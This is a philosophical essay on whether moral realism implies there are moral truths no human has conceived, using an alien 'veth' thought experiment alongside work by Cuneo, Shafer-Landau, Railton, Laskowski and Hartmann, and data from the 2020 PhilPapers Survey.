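# Moral Realism and Moral Truths That No Human Has Yet Conceived

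## What it means for a moral truth to be unconceived

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Philosophers debate it mostly using familiar claims, such as that slavery is wrong or that people ought to keep their promises. But if moral truths do not depend on human opinion, there may also be unconceived moral truths, which no human has yet thought of. People may have overlooked such a truth, or they may lack a concept or capacity needed to grasp it.

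Suppose that a non-human species makes contact and, after decades of translation work, tells humans that they commit a serious wrong nearly every day. The visitors call this wrong "veth", and no human language has a word for it. They apply the word to some funerals but not others, to a common way of ending a conversation, and to one method of growing rice. Anthropologists learn to predict roughly when the visitors will use it, but they cannot see what the acts have in common, let alone what is wrong with them.

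For the report to be true, "veth" has to be a moral word, and the visitors might instead be describing a breach of etiquette or something closer to a taboo. *The Moral Fixed Points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, 2014) offers one possible test. It argues that certain moral propositions set the boundaries of moral thought, so that nobody could think competently about morality while rejecting them. Visitors who saw nothing wrong in torturing innocents for fun would presumably fail this test, and their word would belong to some other practice. The word also has to pick out a feature that the funerals, the conversations and the rice-growing really share, and that feature has to make the acts wrong. Finally, realism requires that the acts be wrong whatever either species feels about them, since otherwise humans would be learning only about the visitors' tastes.

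The name "moral realism" also covers weaker views. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), a realist need only hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this position minimal realism. Robust realism adds that the moral facts are objective, which the entry illustrates with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, and everyone could be wrong about that. Its value of $1,000, however, depends on people and would be higher if everyone thought it worth more. A minimal realist could accept the report about veth even if veth were wrong only because of the visitors' attitudes. A robust realist needs it to be wrong whatever anyone thinks, in which case the visitors could be mistaken too, even if their species is older or cleverer than ours.

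Philosophers call facts of the carbon kind stance-independent. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* roughly defines a fact as stance-independent if a full account of what makes it so mentions no stance, where a stance is an attitude or an attitudinal activity, "whether actual or counterfactual". Hypothetical attitudes therefore count as stances. Perhaps no human now minds veth, but all humans would come to hate it if they knew more and thought harder. If that hypothetical hatred is what makes veth wrong, its wrongness still depends on a stance. Constructivists, who derive moral truths from the standpoint of a valuing or reasoning agent, accept this kind of dependence.

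An obvious objection is that the definition is too strict, since most wrongs involve minds somehow. Cruelty is wrong because it hurts, and a lie requires an intention to deceive. The usual reply is to distinguish attitudes by what they are about. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) describes the truth of a moral claim as objective when it is independent of anyone's attitudes towards the claim itself. Veth can therefore be wrong because of what it does to somebody's mind, but not merely because somebody judges it wrong.

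Finlay also separates the existence of moral facts from their authority, meaning whether morality binds people regardless of what they want. Many realists want to defend both. In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe the idea behind realism as a moral reality "not of our own creation", made up of standards that merit allegiance. On their view, a true report about veth would give humans a reason to stop, but if realism claims only that moral facts exist, the report could be true without settling whether humans have such a reason.

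### Concepts, properties, values and obligations

A concept is a way of thinking of something, whereas the property it picks out is a feature that things have. People had a concept of water for millennia before anyone had the concept of H2O, but what they drank was H2O all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that two terms can refer to one property even though no reflection on their meanings would reveal it. Some realists think that "good" and some naturalistic description might refer to one property in the same way.

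So human acts could have been veth for as long as there have been humans, even though no human had the concept. The visitors' having the concept does little to prove that the property exists. Chemists once had a usable concept of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, but there was no such substance. "Veth" might also refer to a property that humans already know by another name, such as betrayal. Humans would then have gained a second concept of a familiar wrong. That could still be a discovery, as it was with water, but a smaller one than the visitors' report suggested.

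Values also differ from obligations. Something has value if it is good, or worth having or protecting, whereas an obligation is something a person must do. Finlay's examples are the goodness of charity and the obligation to keep promises. A gift can be good without being owed. The visitors reported a wrong, meaning a breached obligation. If they had instead told humans of a great good that nobody on Earth had ever pursued, humans might have had reason for regret but not for guilt. An unconceived value implies that people have done wrong only if we add a premise about what they owe to valuable things, or to each other because of those things.

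### Four ways to miss a moral truth

The report about veth could be news of quite different kinds, depending on what humans were missing.

A moral truth may be unconceived because humans have *never applied a principle they already accept* to the relevant case. Perhaps flooded rice paddies contain a colony of organisms that together make up a single suffering mind. Humans already believe that needless suffering is bad, and lack only the fact about the paddies. Williams (2015) gives a stranger example in a footnote to *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. The corpus callosum is the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and people generally suppose that it helps them produce one consciousness. Williams asks what would follow if it instead let a dominant consciousness in one half give orders to a subordinate one in the other. At worst, America would contain 300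 million slaves, one inside each head. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) retells the story and points out that the conclusion needs no new ethics, only the platitude that one should want to prevent the suffering and domination of conscious beings. Truths of this kind are the least controversial of the four kinds, because a person can admit them while thinking that humans have all the basic principles right.

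Or the visitors might be able to state their principle in plain English, using concepts that humans have, though no human had ever considered it. Williams allows for this when, after a list of familiar controversies, he adds the possibility that people are badly wrong about an issue "that nobody has even raised yet". Nobody can give a current example, since anyone who states such a principle has already conceived it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi comes close in the Notebooks entry *Some Unattractive Meta-Ethical Positions, Free to a Good Home* (2018), which lists views that he finds grim, not obviously self-contradictory, and missing from the literature. One is that the rightness of acts depends on their consequences, but only consequences for trilobites ever mattered, so the world has been ethically neutral since trilobites died out. This view is presumably false, but every word in it is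 ordinary, and it seems very likely that nobody had thought of it before.

A third possibility is that the truth *needs a concept that nobody has*. Shalizi's Notebooks entry compares present-day ethics to mathematics before anyone had worked out "zero", "angle" or "area". People had dim notions of number and space, but it took ages of daily use and occasional genius to turn them into concepts that could express mathematical truths. On this comparison, the current moral vocabulary is as inadequate for expressing moral truths as counting "one, two, many" is for doing mathematics.

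Pogge (2007), in *Is it possible that objective moral truths are out there*, considers a reason to doubt that ethics works like this. The reason is that scientists keep discovering new domains and need new words for them, such as "quasar", whereas morality still concerns the same loving, fighting, lying and helping. Pogge replies that morality's domain also expands, with decisions about cloning, genetic design and facial recognition, and that people will probably come to reject some dominant views even on old issues. He is surely right, but the new words in his examples are technical. People argue about facial recognition using words they already had, such as "privacy" and "harm". His examples make it likely that there are overlooked applications and principles, but they don't settle whether ethics has ever lacked a concept as arithmetic once lacked zero.

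The line between an unconsidered principle and a missing concept is not sharp. Anyone who understands whole numbers and division can learn what "prime number" means from a single sentence. A rough test for "veth" would be whether the visitors could define it well enough for humans to classify new cases correctly. If they could, humans already had the concepts needed to understand it. If humans could learn the word only through long immersion in the visitors' way of life, the case for a missing concept would be much stronger.

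Finally, the truth might *need a capacity that humans lack*. Shalizi writes that a squirrel prefers four nuts to three, but nobody infers that it could grasp Fermat's last theorem. Humans may likewise have evolved a dim ethical sense that registers some moral truths, such as that one should not murder harmless relatives, and be organically incapable of grasping more. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. Shalizi's Notebooks also describe a variant in which humans can grasp every concept involved, but the truth as a whole is far too complicated to fit into their heads. The fragments that do fit would tend to look random or superstitious, and humans might well classify them as folklore. Shalizi imagines a rule that makes attacking a harmless relative obligatory if, and only if, one sees exactly three birds flying west at dawn on the summer solstice. The list of acts that count as veth,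 with its funerals and rice, looks somewhat similar.

People who fail to see a moral truth would find it hard to tell whether they lack only the concept or also the capacity to learn it. Although anyone who learns the concept must have had the capacity, a failed attempt doesn't prove its absence, because a better teacher might have succeeded.

### Existence, transmission and concern

Discussions of unconceived moral truths often conflate three questions: whether any exist, whether anyone could convey them to a being that lacked them, and whether a being that learned one would come to care about it.

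Moral realism does not guarantee that anyone can know the moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting guaranteed access to them, since all humans could be wrong about facts that do not depend on human mental activity. A squirrel's inability to understand Fermat's theorem is no evidence against the theorem. Understanding moral truths does not guarantee caring about them either. Another position on Shalizi's list is that humans can comprehend the moral truths but are constitutionally unable to believe them or act on them.

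Humans could also adopt a new moral concept without learning a moral truth. The visitors might fully succeed in teaching "veth", and humans might grow to abhor it, even though there was never anything wrong with it. Communities have acquired taboos in much this way. A change in moral attitudes after contact would therefore be poor evidence, by itself, that the visitors had conveyed a truth.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a being could sincerely judge something wrong and remain indifferent to it. Internalists about moral motivation hold that a genuine moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it, so a human who felt no motivation at all regarding veth would not really have judged it wrong. Externalists think that judgment and motivation are distinct, and that the link between them depends on the psychology of the creature making the judgment.

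### How philosophers divide

The best evidence on what professional philosophers think about moral realism comes from the PhilPapers Survey, which ran online in October and November 2020. The organisers invited 7,685 people: regular faculty at sizeable philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, judge each option separately, write in an alternative, or say they did not know the issue well enough. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.1% of the 1,719 who answered the question on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1% towards anti-realism, while most of the rest gave some other answer.

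A more detailed question went to a random sixth of respondents and to anyone else who opted in, and 1,024 people answered it. Some endorsed more than one option, so the figures overlap.

| Answer | What it holds | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Moral facts are natural facts, for instance about well-being | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism | Moral facts are of their own kind, outside what the sciences study | 26.6% |
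| Constructivism | Moral truths follow from the standpoint of a valuing or reasoning agent | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | Moral statements express attitudes or plans | 10.6% |
| Error theory | Moral statements try to describe moral facts, and there are none | 5.3% |

Counting only people who chose a single option, about 62% chose realism when the alternative was anti-realism, but the two realist answers in the table add up to only about 52%. Part of the gap may be due to differences between the two groups of respondents. More likely, most of it arose because the first question offered only the labels, and some constructivists, who think that there are moral truths, took "realism" in its minimal sense. If so, 62% overstates support for stance-independent moral truth.

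In the PhilPapers survey, 41.0% of respondents favored internalism, the view that moral judgment must motivate, and 39.3% favored externalism. When asked which normative concept is most fundamental, 37.4% chose value, 25.4% reasons, 14.2% "ought" and 7.3% fit. There is therefore no settled view on whether someone looking for unconceived moral truths should expect the most fundamental ones to concern new goods or new duties.

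Figures like these show that realism is a mainstream position that a critic has to answer, but they are much weaker evidence that it is true. The survey's organisers said it was unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and did not claim that their results point towards it. The sample also comes mostly from one tradition, since 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. Americans were slightly more inclined to realism than others, and Europeans slightly less. When the count includes people who skipped the question, adjusting for respondents' gender and specialisms lowers the main result only from 59.8% to 57.7%. More importantly, none of the hundred questions was about moral truths that humans have missed. A respondent who chose "moral realism" may well believe that humans already know nearly everything morality requires of them, and that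 their difficulty is in doing it.

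## The realist case that humans have missed moral truths

Many realists think it very unlikely that humans already know nearly everything about morality, and their reasoning usually goes something like this:

1. Some moral claims are true, and their truth does not depend on what anyone believes.
2. People's moral beliefs can therefore fall short of the truth. People may believe something false, or have no belief at all about something true.
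3. Nothing guarantees that human inquiry into morality is finished.
4. So humans have probably missed some moral truths.

Step 2 follows from step 1, and step 3 is hard to deny, but together they show only that humans *could* have missed something. Whether the first player can force a win at noughts and crosses does not depend on anyone's opinion, and nothing guaranteed that people would work out the answer. They did, though (the second player can always force a draw), and there is very little left to discover about the game. Morality may also be a small subject that humans have more or less finished. To show that humans have probably missed something, a realist has to argue that morality is large or difficult compared with the effort people have put into it, or else point to a record of past mistakes, as Michael Huemer does. The argument depends mostly on this further premise, which the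 three steps leave unstated.

It is also easy to conclude that humans have missed moral truths if trivial ones count. Presumably nobody has ever asked whether it is wrong to break a promise to a left-handed beekeeper in order to watch a regatta. Anyone with views about promises can answer at once, so the fact that nobody has asked is no evidence that humans lack a principle, let alone a concept. The realist argument is interesting only if it supports the claim that humans have missed less trivial truths.

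### Non-naturalists and the comparison with mathematics

Derek Parfit thought that people had so far put little effort into non-religious ethics. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that belief in gods kept people from developing moral reasoning freely, and that until recently very few atheists made ethics their life's work. He suggests as examples the Buddha, Confucius and a few Greeks and Romans, and much later Hume and Sidgwick. He concludes that non-religious ethics is at an early stage, and that nobody can yet tell whether people will come to agree about it as they do about mathematics.

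This is some evidence that there are more moral truths to find, but Parfit may be undercounting earlier work. Medieval theologians argued carefully about war, lending and lying, and many of their arguments work just as well without God. If that work counts, the subject is old, and a realist needs another explanation of why so many moral truths would remain undiscovered.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel writes that even the most civilised people have only a haphazard understanding of how to live, and that it is conceited to think humans know the basic principles of morality and have only to apply them. He thinks it equally conceited to conclude that no truth exists where humans cannot easily find one. Nicolai Hartmann had earlier made a similar claim about values. Nagel's criticism applies to realists who think ethics is nearly finished, but he gives little argument that they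 are wrong.

Step 1 also needs a defence, and David Enoch offers one in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), which argues for a non-naturalist form of robust realism. Björnsson and Francén Olinder set out and criticise his two main arguments in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*. The first argument compares how people should settle conflicts of preference with how they should settle moral disagreements. If one friend wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, they should toss a coin or take turns. But if two researchers disagree about whether to use a slightly cheaper experiment that makes animals suffer, the one who objects may stand her ground, much as someone who knows which wire will defuse a bomb may insist on cutting that one. Enoch infers that moral disagreements are about facts and not preferences. His critics reply that anti-realists can explain the contrast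 too, because anyone who judges that the objector is right has already judged that her plan takes proper account of everyone's preferences, which leaves nothing for a coin toss to settle.

The second argument concerns deliberation. Someone deliberating about whether to leave a job, and not just picking an option, assumes that her question has an answer, which she is "trying to discover, not create". People cannot rationally give up deliberating, and Enoch thinks this justifies them in believing in the normative facts that deliberation requires, much as scientists are justified in believing in unobservable things that their best explanations require.

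Björnsson and Francén Olinder answer that the deliberator needs only some constraint that does not mention her own attitudes. She might aim to maximise total happiness, for instance, without adding the condition "as long as I care about happiness". She can then get the answer wrong even if there are no irreducible moral facts. This is a good reply for constraints that people already accept, but it doesn't explain how somebody could be missing a constraint she has never accepted, as an unconceived principle would be. A realist can explain this easily, although the explanation won't persuade anyone who doubts that such principles exist.

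In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson and colleagues try to explain why moral truths would hold before anyone thought of them. They argue that the moral status of certain kinds of act is part of what those acts are. If so, humiliating people for fun was wrong before any people existed, and veth, if it is wrong at all, may always have been wrong. They also defend a general principle about treating whatever has morally relevant worth, such as a person's well-being, in a way that befits it. Humans could accept this principle without knowing that a particular thing has worth, or that some way of treating it is unbefitting. But the book's method starts from "data", meaning pretheoretical claims that a theory has to accommodate and explain, so it is better suited to explaining familiar morality than to finding moral truths that nobody has conceived.

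Non-naturalists often liken such truths to undiscovered mathematics, since there were infinitely many prime numbers before anyone proved it. Earlier work by Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, who later co-wrote *The Moral Universe*, suggests a more exact version of the comparison. On their view, concepts are abstract things that exist whether or not anyone uses them. Some are concepts "we have yet to discover", and humans may never grasp others, perhaps because they are too complex. Some claims are true because of what the concepts in them are, and these conceptual truths need not be obvious. One of their examples is that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge. Philosophers had long had every concept they needed to see this, but nearly all of them missed it until Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963.

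A common objection is that ethics does not look much like mathematics. Leiter Reports' *Rosenberg on intractable moral disagreement* (2015) quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg as saying that a moral sense might be worth taking seriously if morality were like mathematics, where experts all agree that they know many truths with certainty. But *Moral Epistemology* (2012) argues that the differences between the two subjects, if anything, make moral realism more plausible than mathematical realism, so it is hard to reject moral realism on epistemic grounds while accepting mathematical realism.

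For unconceived truths, a bigger difference between mathematics and morality is how people would recognise a discovery. Others can check a mathematician's proof of a strange new theorem step by step, but a philosopher can support a strange new moral principle only with cases and arguments, and people who find the principle alien may reasonably conclude that she has made a mistake somewhere.

### Missed moral truths as missed empirical facts

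Naturalist realists can more easily say what discovering a moral truth would look like, because they think moral facts are natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Richard Boyd and Peter Railton as examples. It also notes that some realists use moral facts to explain events, as when they say that kindness promotes cooperation or that Hitler's depravity explains what he did. If moral facts have effects, people might notice the effects of one they have never thought of.

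In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd treats goodness as a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship and control over one's own life, and that tend to support each other. It is so an empirical question which needs humans have, and people learn this partly by seeing what happens when societies change. Sailors needed vitamin C long before anyone had the concept of a vitamin. Humans might likewise have a social need that nobody has named, and an arrangement that frustrates it might do harm that people blame on other things. Finding a missed moral truth would mean identifying the need and showing that meeting it supports the rest of the cluster.

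Boyd also has an account of how people could talk about wrongness while knowing little about it. As Cuneo and Shafer-Landau explain it, "wrong" applies to wrong actions because the property of wrongness causally regulates how people use the word. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) cites Boyd's claim that the subject matter of a community's moral inquiry is, in the relevant sense, independent of its theories and beliefs. So if veth is among the things that already regulate the word "wrong", the word has always covered veth.

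Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) starts from what is good for a single person. He imagines a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, whereas clear liquids would help. According to Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what a fully informed version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids, he will feel better and may start to want them without understanding why. Railton thinks something similar happens in societies, where neglecting some people's interests tends to produce discontent, which can push moral norms in the right direction. A society could then move towards a moral truth before any of its members could state it.

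Railton's appeal to what an informed Lonnie would want seems to depend on a hypothetical attitude, which Cuneo counts as a stance. Railton can answer that the informed Lonnie only serves to pick out facts about bodies and liquids, and that these facts determine what is good for him. Whether Railton's view is robust or merely minimal realism depends on whether that answer succeeds.

On a naturalist view of this kind, humans could investigate veth without first learning to see it as the visitors do. They could compare villages that use the suspect method of growing rice with villages that don't, and look for a difference in how people fare that no known cause explains. Harris gives a popular version of the general claim in *clarifying the landscape*, arguing that moral truths must fall within an understanding of how conscious minds arise, and that this understanding may never be complete.

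Many of these discoveries, though, would be moral only in a limited sense. If researchers found that the rice method makes people miserable, they would only have found a new application of a principle that humans already accept. Naturalism makes it very likely that humans have missed truths of this uncontroversial kind. A naturalist who expects bigger surprises would have to say that people are wrong about what goodness consists in, and field studies of rice farmers seem unlikely to settle whether they are.

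### Obligations that nobody can know about

So far the argument has assumed that a moral truth can apply to people who have no way of knowing it. This is controversial for obligations. In *Unknowable Obligations*, Sorensen (1995) describes a person who faces two buttons. One will destroy Greensboro and the other will save it. Doing nothing also destroys it, and she has no way to tell which button is which. Sorensen says she ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves the city. He then asks whether she has an *obligation* to push it.

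Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, discusses a principle he calls Access, which says that nobody can be obligated to do something without being able to know of the obligation. Access is appealing because someone who pushed the wrong button could say that she had no way of knowing. That seems a good excuse, and it is tempting to infer that a person with a good excuse did nothing wrong. People who reject Access reply that the excuse removes only the blame. Sider accepts roughly this principle about blame, on which people deserve blame for what they do only if they were able to know that they would deserve it. He stays neutral on whether Access is true, but defends it against Sorensen's objections.

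One of these objections is that Access would make far too much knowable. If people can always know their obligations, they must also be able to know the facts those obligations rest on, which might include God's existence. Sider answers that obligations rest on God's existence only if something like the divine command theory is true, and that defenders of Access need not accept such a theory. More generally, they will reject any theory that bases obligations on facts the agent can't know, such as consequences in the distant future. This reply is consistent, but it shows how much Access assumes, since anyone who thinks an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right has already rejected it.

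Sorensen also objects that Access would let people escape their duties by staying ignorant. Suppose an heir worries that her parents' will requires her to give money to charity, and burns it unread. Access implies that she then has no obligation to donate. Sider accepts this, but points out that she could have read the will before burning it. Access therefore allows that she had an obligation to donate at that time, and also an obligation not to burn the will. Sorensen replies that she might keep herself ignorant of the second obligation too, and so on. Sider answers that each step of this regress is a new case, in which the defender of Access can say that the latest evasion was itself wrong.

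The person in front of the buttons knows that destroying a city is wrong and lacks only an ordinary fact about the wiring. With veth, humans lack the moral knowledge itself, but Access applies in the same way. If Access is true and humans could not have known about veth before the visitors arrived, then humans had not been doing wrong. The visitors' accusation would have been false when they made it, and would have become true of later acts once they had taught people enough to understand it. Realists who find this absurd have a reason to reject Access and keep only the principle about blame.

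Even a defender of Access can accept that there was something to discover. Veth could have been bad all along without anyone having an obligation to avoid it. A lot also depends on what "can know" means. If a large enough study of rice farming would have revealed the wrong, in one sense humans could have known about it for centuries, though no individual farmer could have.

### The moral fixed points

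Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny that nearly anything could turn out to be morally required, even if moral truth does not depend on belief. They do so partly to answer critics who say that evolution would have led humans to the moral truth only by luck. They argue that the boundaries of moral thought are marked by moral fixed points, which are substantive claims about "beings like us". For example, it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation, to humiliate others simply for pleasure, or to break a promise someone is relying on just because keeping it is inconvenient. Another fixed point is that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires little sacrifice. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau regard these claims as conceptual truths, so that the concept of wrongness itself includes recreational slaughter. In their view, someone who denies this has a conceptual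 deficiency, though she may not be confused and may have been convinced by a clever argument.

"Beings like us" are mortal and embodied, feel pleasure and pain, can form friendships, have some empathy, can reason a little, and do not suffer complete amnesia every day. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add this qualification because killing might not be wrong in, for example, a world where people who are killed soon regenerate. They doubt that this is a real possibility but prefer not to rely on that doubt. So if the visitors are different enough from us, they might allow things among themselves that the fixed points prohibit among humans, but they could not competently think that humans may treat each other in those ways.

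The fixed points rule out some surprises. Nobody could discover that only consequences for trilobites matter, because then slaughtering a person would not be wrong at all. But most of the claims on the list concern serious harms done for trivial reasons, and they don't cover funerals or rice. They are also *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. Breaking a promise for convenience may be wrong, so far as it goes, but the fixed points don't include a complete list of what might outweigh that wrong, and humans may not have conceived of some of these considerations. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau admit that they may have made mistakes in compiling the list and call it an "open question how much more truth there is" beyond it.

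Evers and Streumer (2016) make the main objection in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* A Christian might think that no faith could be Christianity without the claim that God rewards benevolence. But that would not make the claim a conceptual truth, since it is false if God does not exist. At most, it could be a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is wrong, can accept this conditional claim without any conceptual deficiency.

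Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that wrongness, unlike God, requires nothing extra of the world, so the concept applies once there is a slaughter. Evers and Streumer argue that this reply proves too much. They imagine an "anti-moralist" whose concept of wrongness-anti guides her actions and her blame just as wrongness guides other people's. She thinks it is wrong-anti to *stop* a recreational slaughter, and claims that this is a conceptual truth. If a concept can apply without requiring anything extra of the world, hers applies too, and nothing shows that people should follow one concept rather than the other. Ordinary non-naturalists resolve this by saying that some acts really are wrong and that none are wrong-anti, but this is a claim about the world that the concepts alone do not establish.

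The objection seems right. The fixed points still limit what morality could contain if there is any, so they exclude the trilobite view, but not the more drastic surprise that nothing is right or wrong.

### How much is left, and how to look for it

Laskowski (2017), in *Epistemic modesty in ethics*, offers one of the fullest defences of the premise that morality is large compared with the effort people have made to understand it. Laskowski starts with a simple utilitarian rule, that one must always do whatever produces the most pleasure at the time, and tests it against a series of cases. In the first, somebody would get 12 units of pleasure from gardening this afternoon and 8 from a trip to the dump. Fetching her gardening tools first would reduce her pleasure by 1 unit, whereas loading the truck for the dump would add 1. Under the rule, she must load the truck now and then garden, but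 she can't do both. So the rule has to assess whole sequences of acts, in which case fetching the tools and gardening yields 11 units, and loading the truck and going to the dump yields 9.

In the next case, Alf's former fiancée invites him to her wedding. The best outcome would be for him to attend and behave well, but he would in fact behave badly, so it seems he should decline. The rule therefore has to specify whether it concerns what Alf could do or what he would do. In another case, two people each have two buttons, A and B. They produce the most pleasure if both push B, somewhat less if both push A, and great pain if they push different ones. If both push A, neither could have done better by switching alone, but they seem to have failed to meet a joint obligation.

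Each case reveals a morally significant feature that the previous version of the rule had ignored. Laskowski treats the series as a miniature history of ethics, and also cites the ethics of war. Writers on that subject traditionally asked when to go to war and how to fight, and have recently begun to ask how to end a war and what to do afterwards. Starting from principles doesn't avoid the problem, since Sidgwick kept adjusting his supposedly self-evident axioms through seven editions of one book. Laskowski infers that there will always be morally significant features that people are unaware of. If so, no creature like us will ever believe the complete ethical theory, and so none will know it, because knowing something requires believing it.

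Laskowski allows that people can know a great deal about the true theory, and that God might know all of it. So might an alien who had tracked the molecules of the solar system for 150,000 years and knew exactly how words such as "wrong" get their reference. But even two ideally rational people who agreed about everything could both be missing the same feature.

This is good evidence that some features remain undiscovered today. It is weaker evidence that there always will be some, because a long run of discoveries could also come from a finite list. Laskowski's examples are also fairly modest. Anyone who understands choice can learn in about a minute the difference between what Alf could do and what he would do, so by the rough test for "veth", this is an unconsidered principle and not a missing concept.

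People might find any undiscovered moral truths through what Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, calls radical moral theorising. A philosopher looks for a theory that is consistent, simple and deep, and lets it overrule many of the moral judgments she started with. She could then arrive at a principle that nobody had held. Zhao argues that the natural justification for this method presupposes realism, in a broad sense that includes mind-dependent moral truths.

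The justification is probabilistic. Suppose that people judge ten kinds of act to be wrong, such as injuring others and breaking promises. If there are many unrelated duties, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of right and wrong. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there are five candidates for that feature, there are only five possibilities. Because the actual pattern is one of far fewer possibilities on the second hypothesis, that hypothesis is more likely to be true unless the first was far more plausible to begin with. The simpler hypothesis may be more likely even if it contradicts some existing judgments, since those may be mistaken.

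These numbers are based on the assumption that every combination of duties is equally likely. A pluralist such as W. D. Ross, who thought that several basic duties were self-evident, has no reason to accept that. But the argument makes sense for a realist, because it concerns which theory is more likely to match the moral facts. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, so they need another reason to prefer simple theories. They might say that simple theories are easier to use. Zhao replies that ordinary people make most moral judgments without effort, whereas applying utilitarianism can require very difficult calculations.

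Realists also disagree about how much to trust the method. Zhao suggests that naturalists tend to favor it because they expect the natural world to have simple explanations, while non-naturalists have less reason to expect a separate moral domain to be simple. This is awkward for a non-naturalist who thinks much of morality is undiscovered. If Laskowski is right that morally significant features keep turning up, any simple theory probably leaves some of them out.

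## Undiscovered values in Scheler and Hartmann

The German philosophers Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann thought that ethics rests on many separate values, such as justice, purity and courage, which exist whether or not anyone has ever felt them. Scheler set out this view in *Formalism in Ethics* (1913–16). Hartmann developed it in his *Ethics* (1926), which is probably still the fullest account of how people discover values and lose sight of them.

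Scheler argued, against Immanuel Kant, that people can find things out through some feelings. Kant thought that feelings vary too much to support a moral law. For Scheler, a toothache is only a state, but admiration is directed at something and presents it as having worth. He also distinguished values from the things that have them. A man betrayed by his friend loses something good, but the value of friendship doesn't change. Cicovacki (2014), in *The Analysis of Wonder*, explains that for Hartmann, too, experience shows only how well or badly something realises a value, and that people grasp the value itself *a priori*, without generalising from examples.

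Scheler and Hartmann disagreed about how values are organised. Scheler believed in a single, "absolutely invariable" ranking with the holy at the top, and thought that only people's preferences among values change over time. Cicovacki notes that Hartmann replaced the single ranking with several and left out religious values because they depend on God's existence, which Hartmann thought nobody could establish.

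### Values as ideal objects

Hartmann thought that values exist in the same timeless way as mathematical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann* lists three other similarities he saw between them. People have mapped parts of both realms, but nobody knows the overall structure of either. Many mathematical structures have no physical instance, and some values may have none either. Mathematical and ethical claims are both meant to hold universally.

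On Hartmann's view, there could be a virtue that nobody has ever possessed. This separates him from naturalists such as Boyd, because a value that nothing has ever realised has no effects for researchers to find.

The comparison with mathematics has limits, because Hartmann thought that every value, unlike a number, carries an "ought-to-be", a claim that the world should realise it. Hausen (2019), in *Werte als Seinsnormen*, calls this combination of ideal object and objective norm "highly defeasible". Hartmann did not equate the ought-to-be with a duty. For example, it ought to be that nobody dies young, even where nobody can prevent an early death.

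Hartmann, in *Moral Values*, the second volume of the *Ethics*, adds that moral values belong only to persons and their acts, and that they presuppose other goods. An honest man could not be better than a thief if the things thieves take were worth nothing. Those goods don't depend on moral values in turn, since things could be valuable even if no one were honest. If this is right, some moral values may be undiscovered because the goods they presuppose are undiscovered. People who saw no worth in a thing, for example, would hardly see what was admirable about sharing it.

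### A small circle that moves

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartmann wrote that awareness of value "cuts out a little circle of something seen" and that this circle wanders about the realm of values, which themselves stay fixed. Human beings can in principle feel the full range of values, but they encounter only a few through the ethos of their culture, meaning its settled pattern of valuing. The encyclopedia compares this to a "use it or lose it" model of language learning. On this account, people who are blind to a value usually have the capacity to feel it, and their blindness might be cured.

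An individual's view of values also changes with age, maturity and circumstances. Hartmann remarks that someone who is hungry or in pain loses the sense for spiritual enjoyments. A whole age can also become blind to values, and he thought this was happening to his own. Small, in *An Enquiry into Nicolai Hartmann's Appreciation of Nietzsche's Axiology*, quotes his complaint that modern people rush from one sensation to the next until nothing moves them, and then pride themselves on being unimpressed. Moralists have said this about many periods, so it is weak evidence that Europeans of the 1920s were missing any particular value.

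People who come to see one value may lose sight of another, for two reasons. The circle of values they can see is small, so when it moves to take in a new value, an old one may drop out. Values also conflict. Hartmann thought that the hardest moral choices set one real value against another, and that people are always tempted to end the conflict by siding with one. Those who do so come to misunderstand the other value and may see it as mere weakness. His example is Friedrich Nietzsche, who saw the worth of caring about humanity's distant future and went on to deny that loving one's neighbour had any worth.

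If Hartmann is right, moral discoveries don't simply accumulate, and a society that sees a value we have missed may be unable to see one that is obvious to us. The visitors who reported "veth" might therefore have as much to learn from us as we have to learn from them. Mathematics seems to work differently, since mathematicians who learned calculus did not lose their understanding of prime numbers.

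### How people find a new value

Hartmann thought that people feel a value before they can describe it, and that philosophers describe it only later. Sensibility theorists, who hold that moral properties are those that merit certain emotions, agree that feeling is needed, but unlike Hartmann they don't place values in a timeless realm. *Nicolai Hartmann* (2002), an essay subtitled "Proper Ethics is Atheistic", adds that people are more likely to notice what ought to be when it is missing or threatened. For example, villagers may not think of quiet as a good until somebody builds a motorway nearby.

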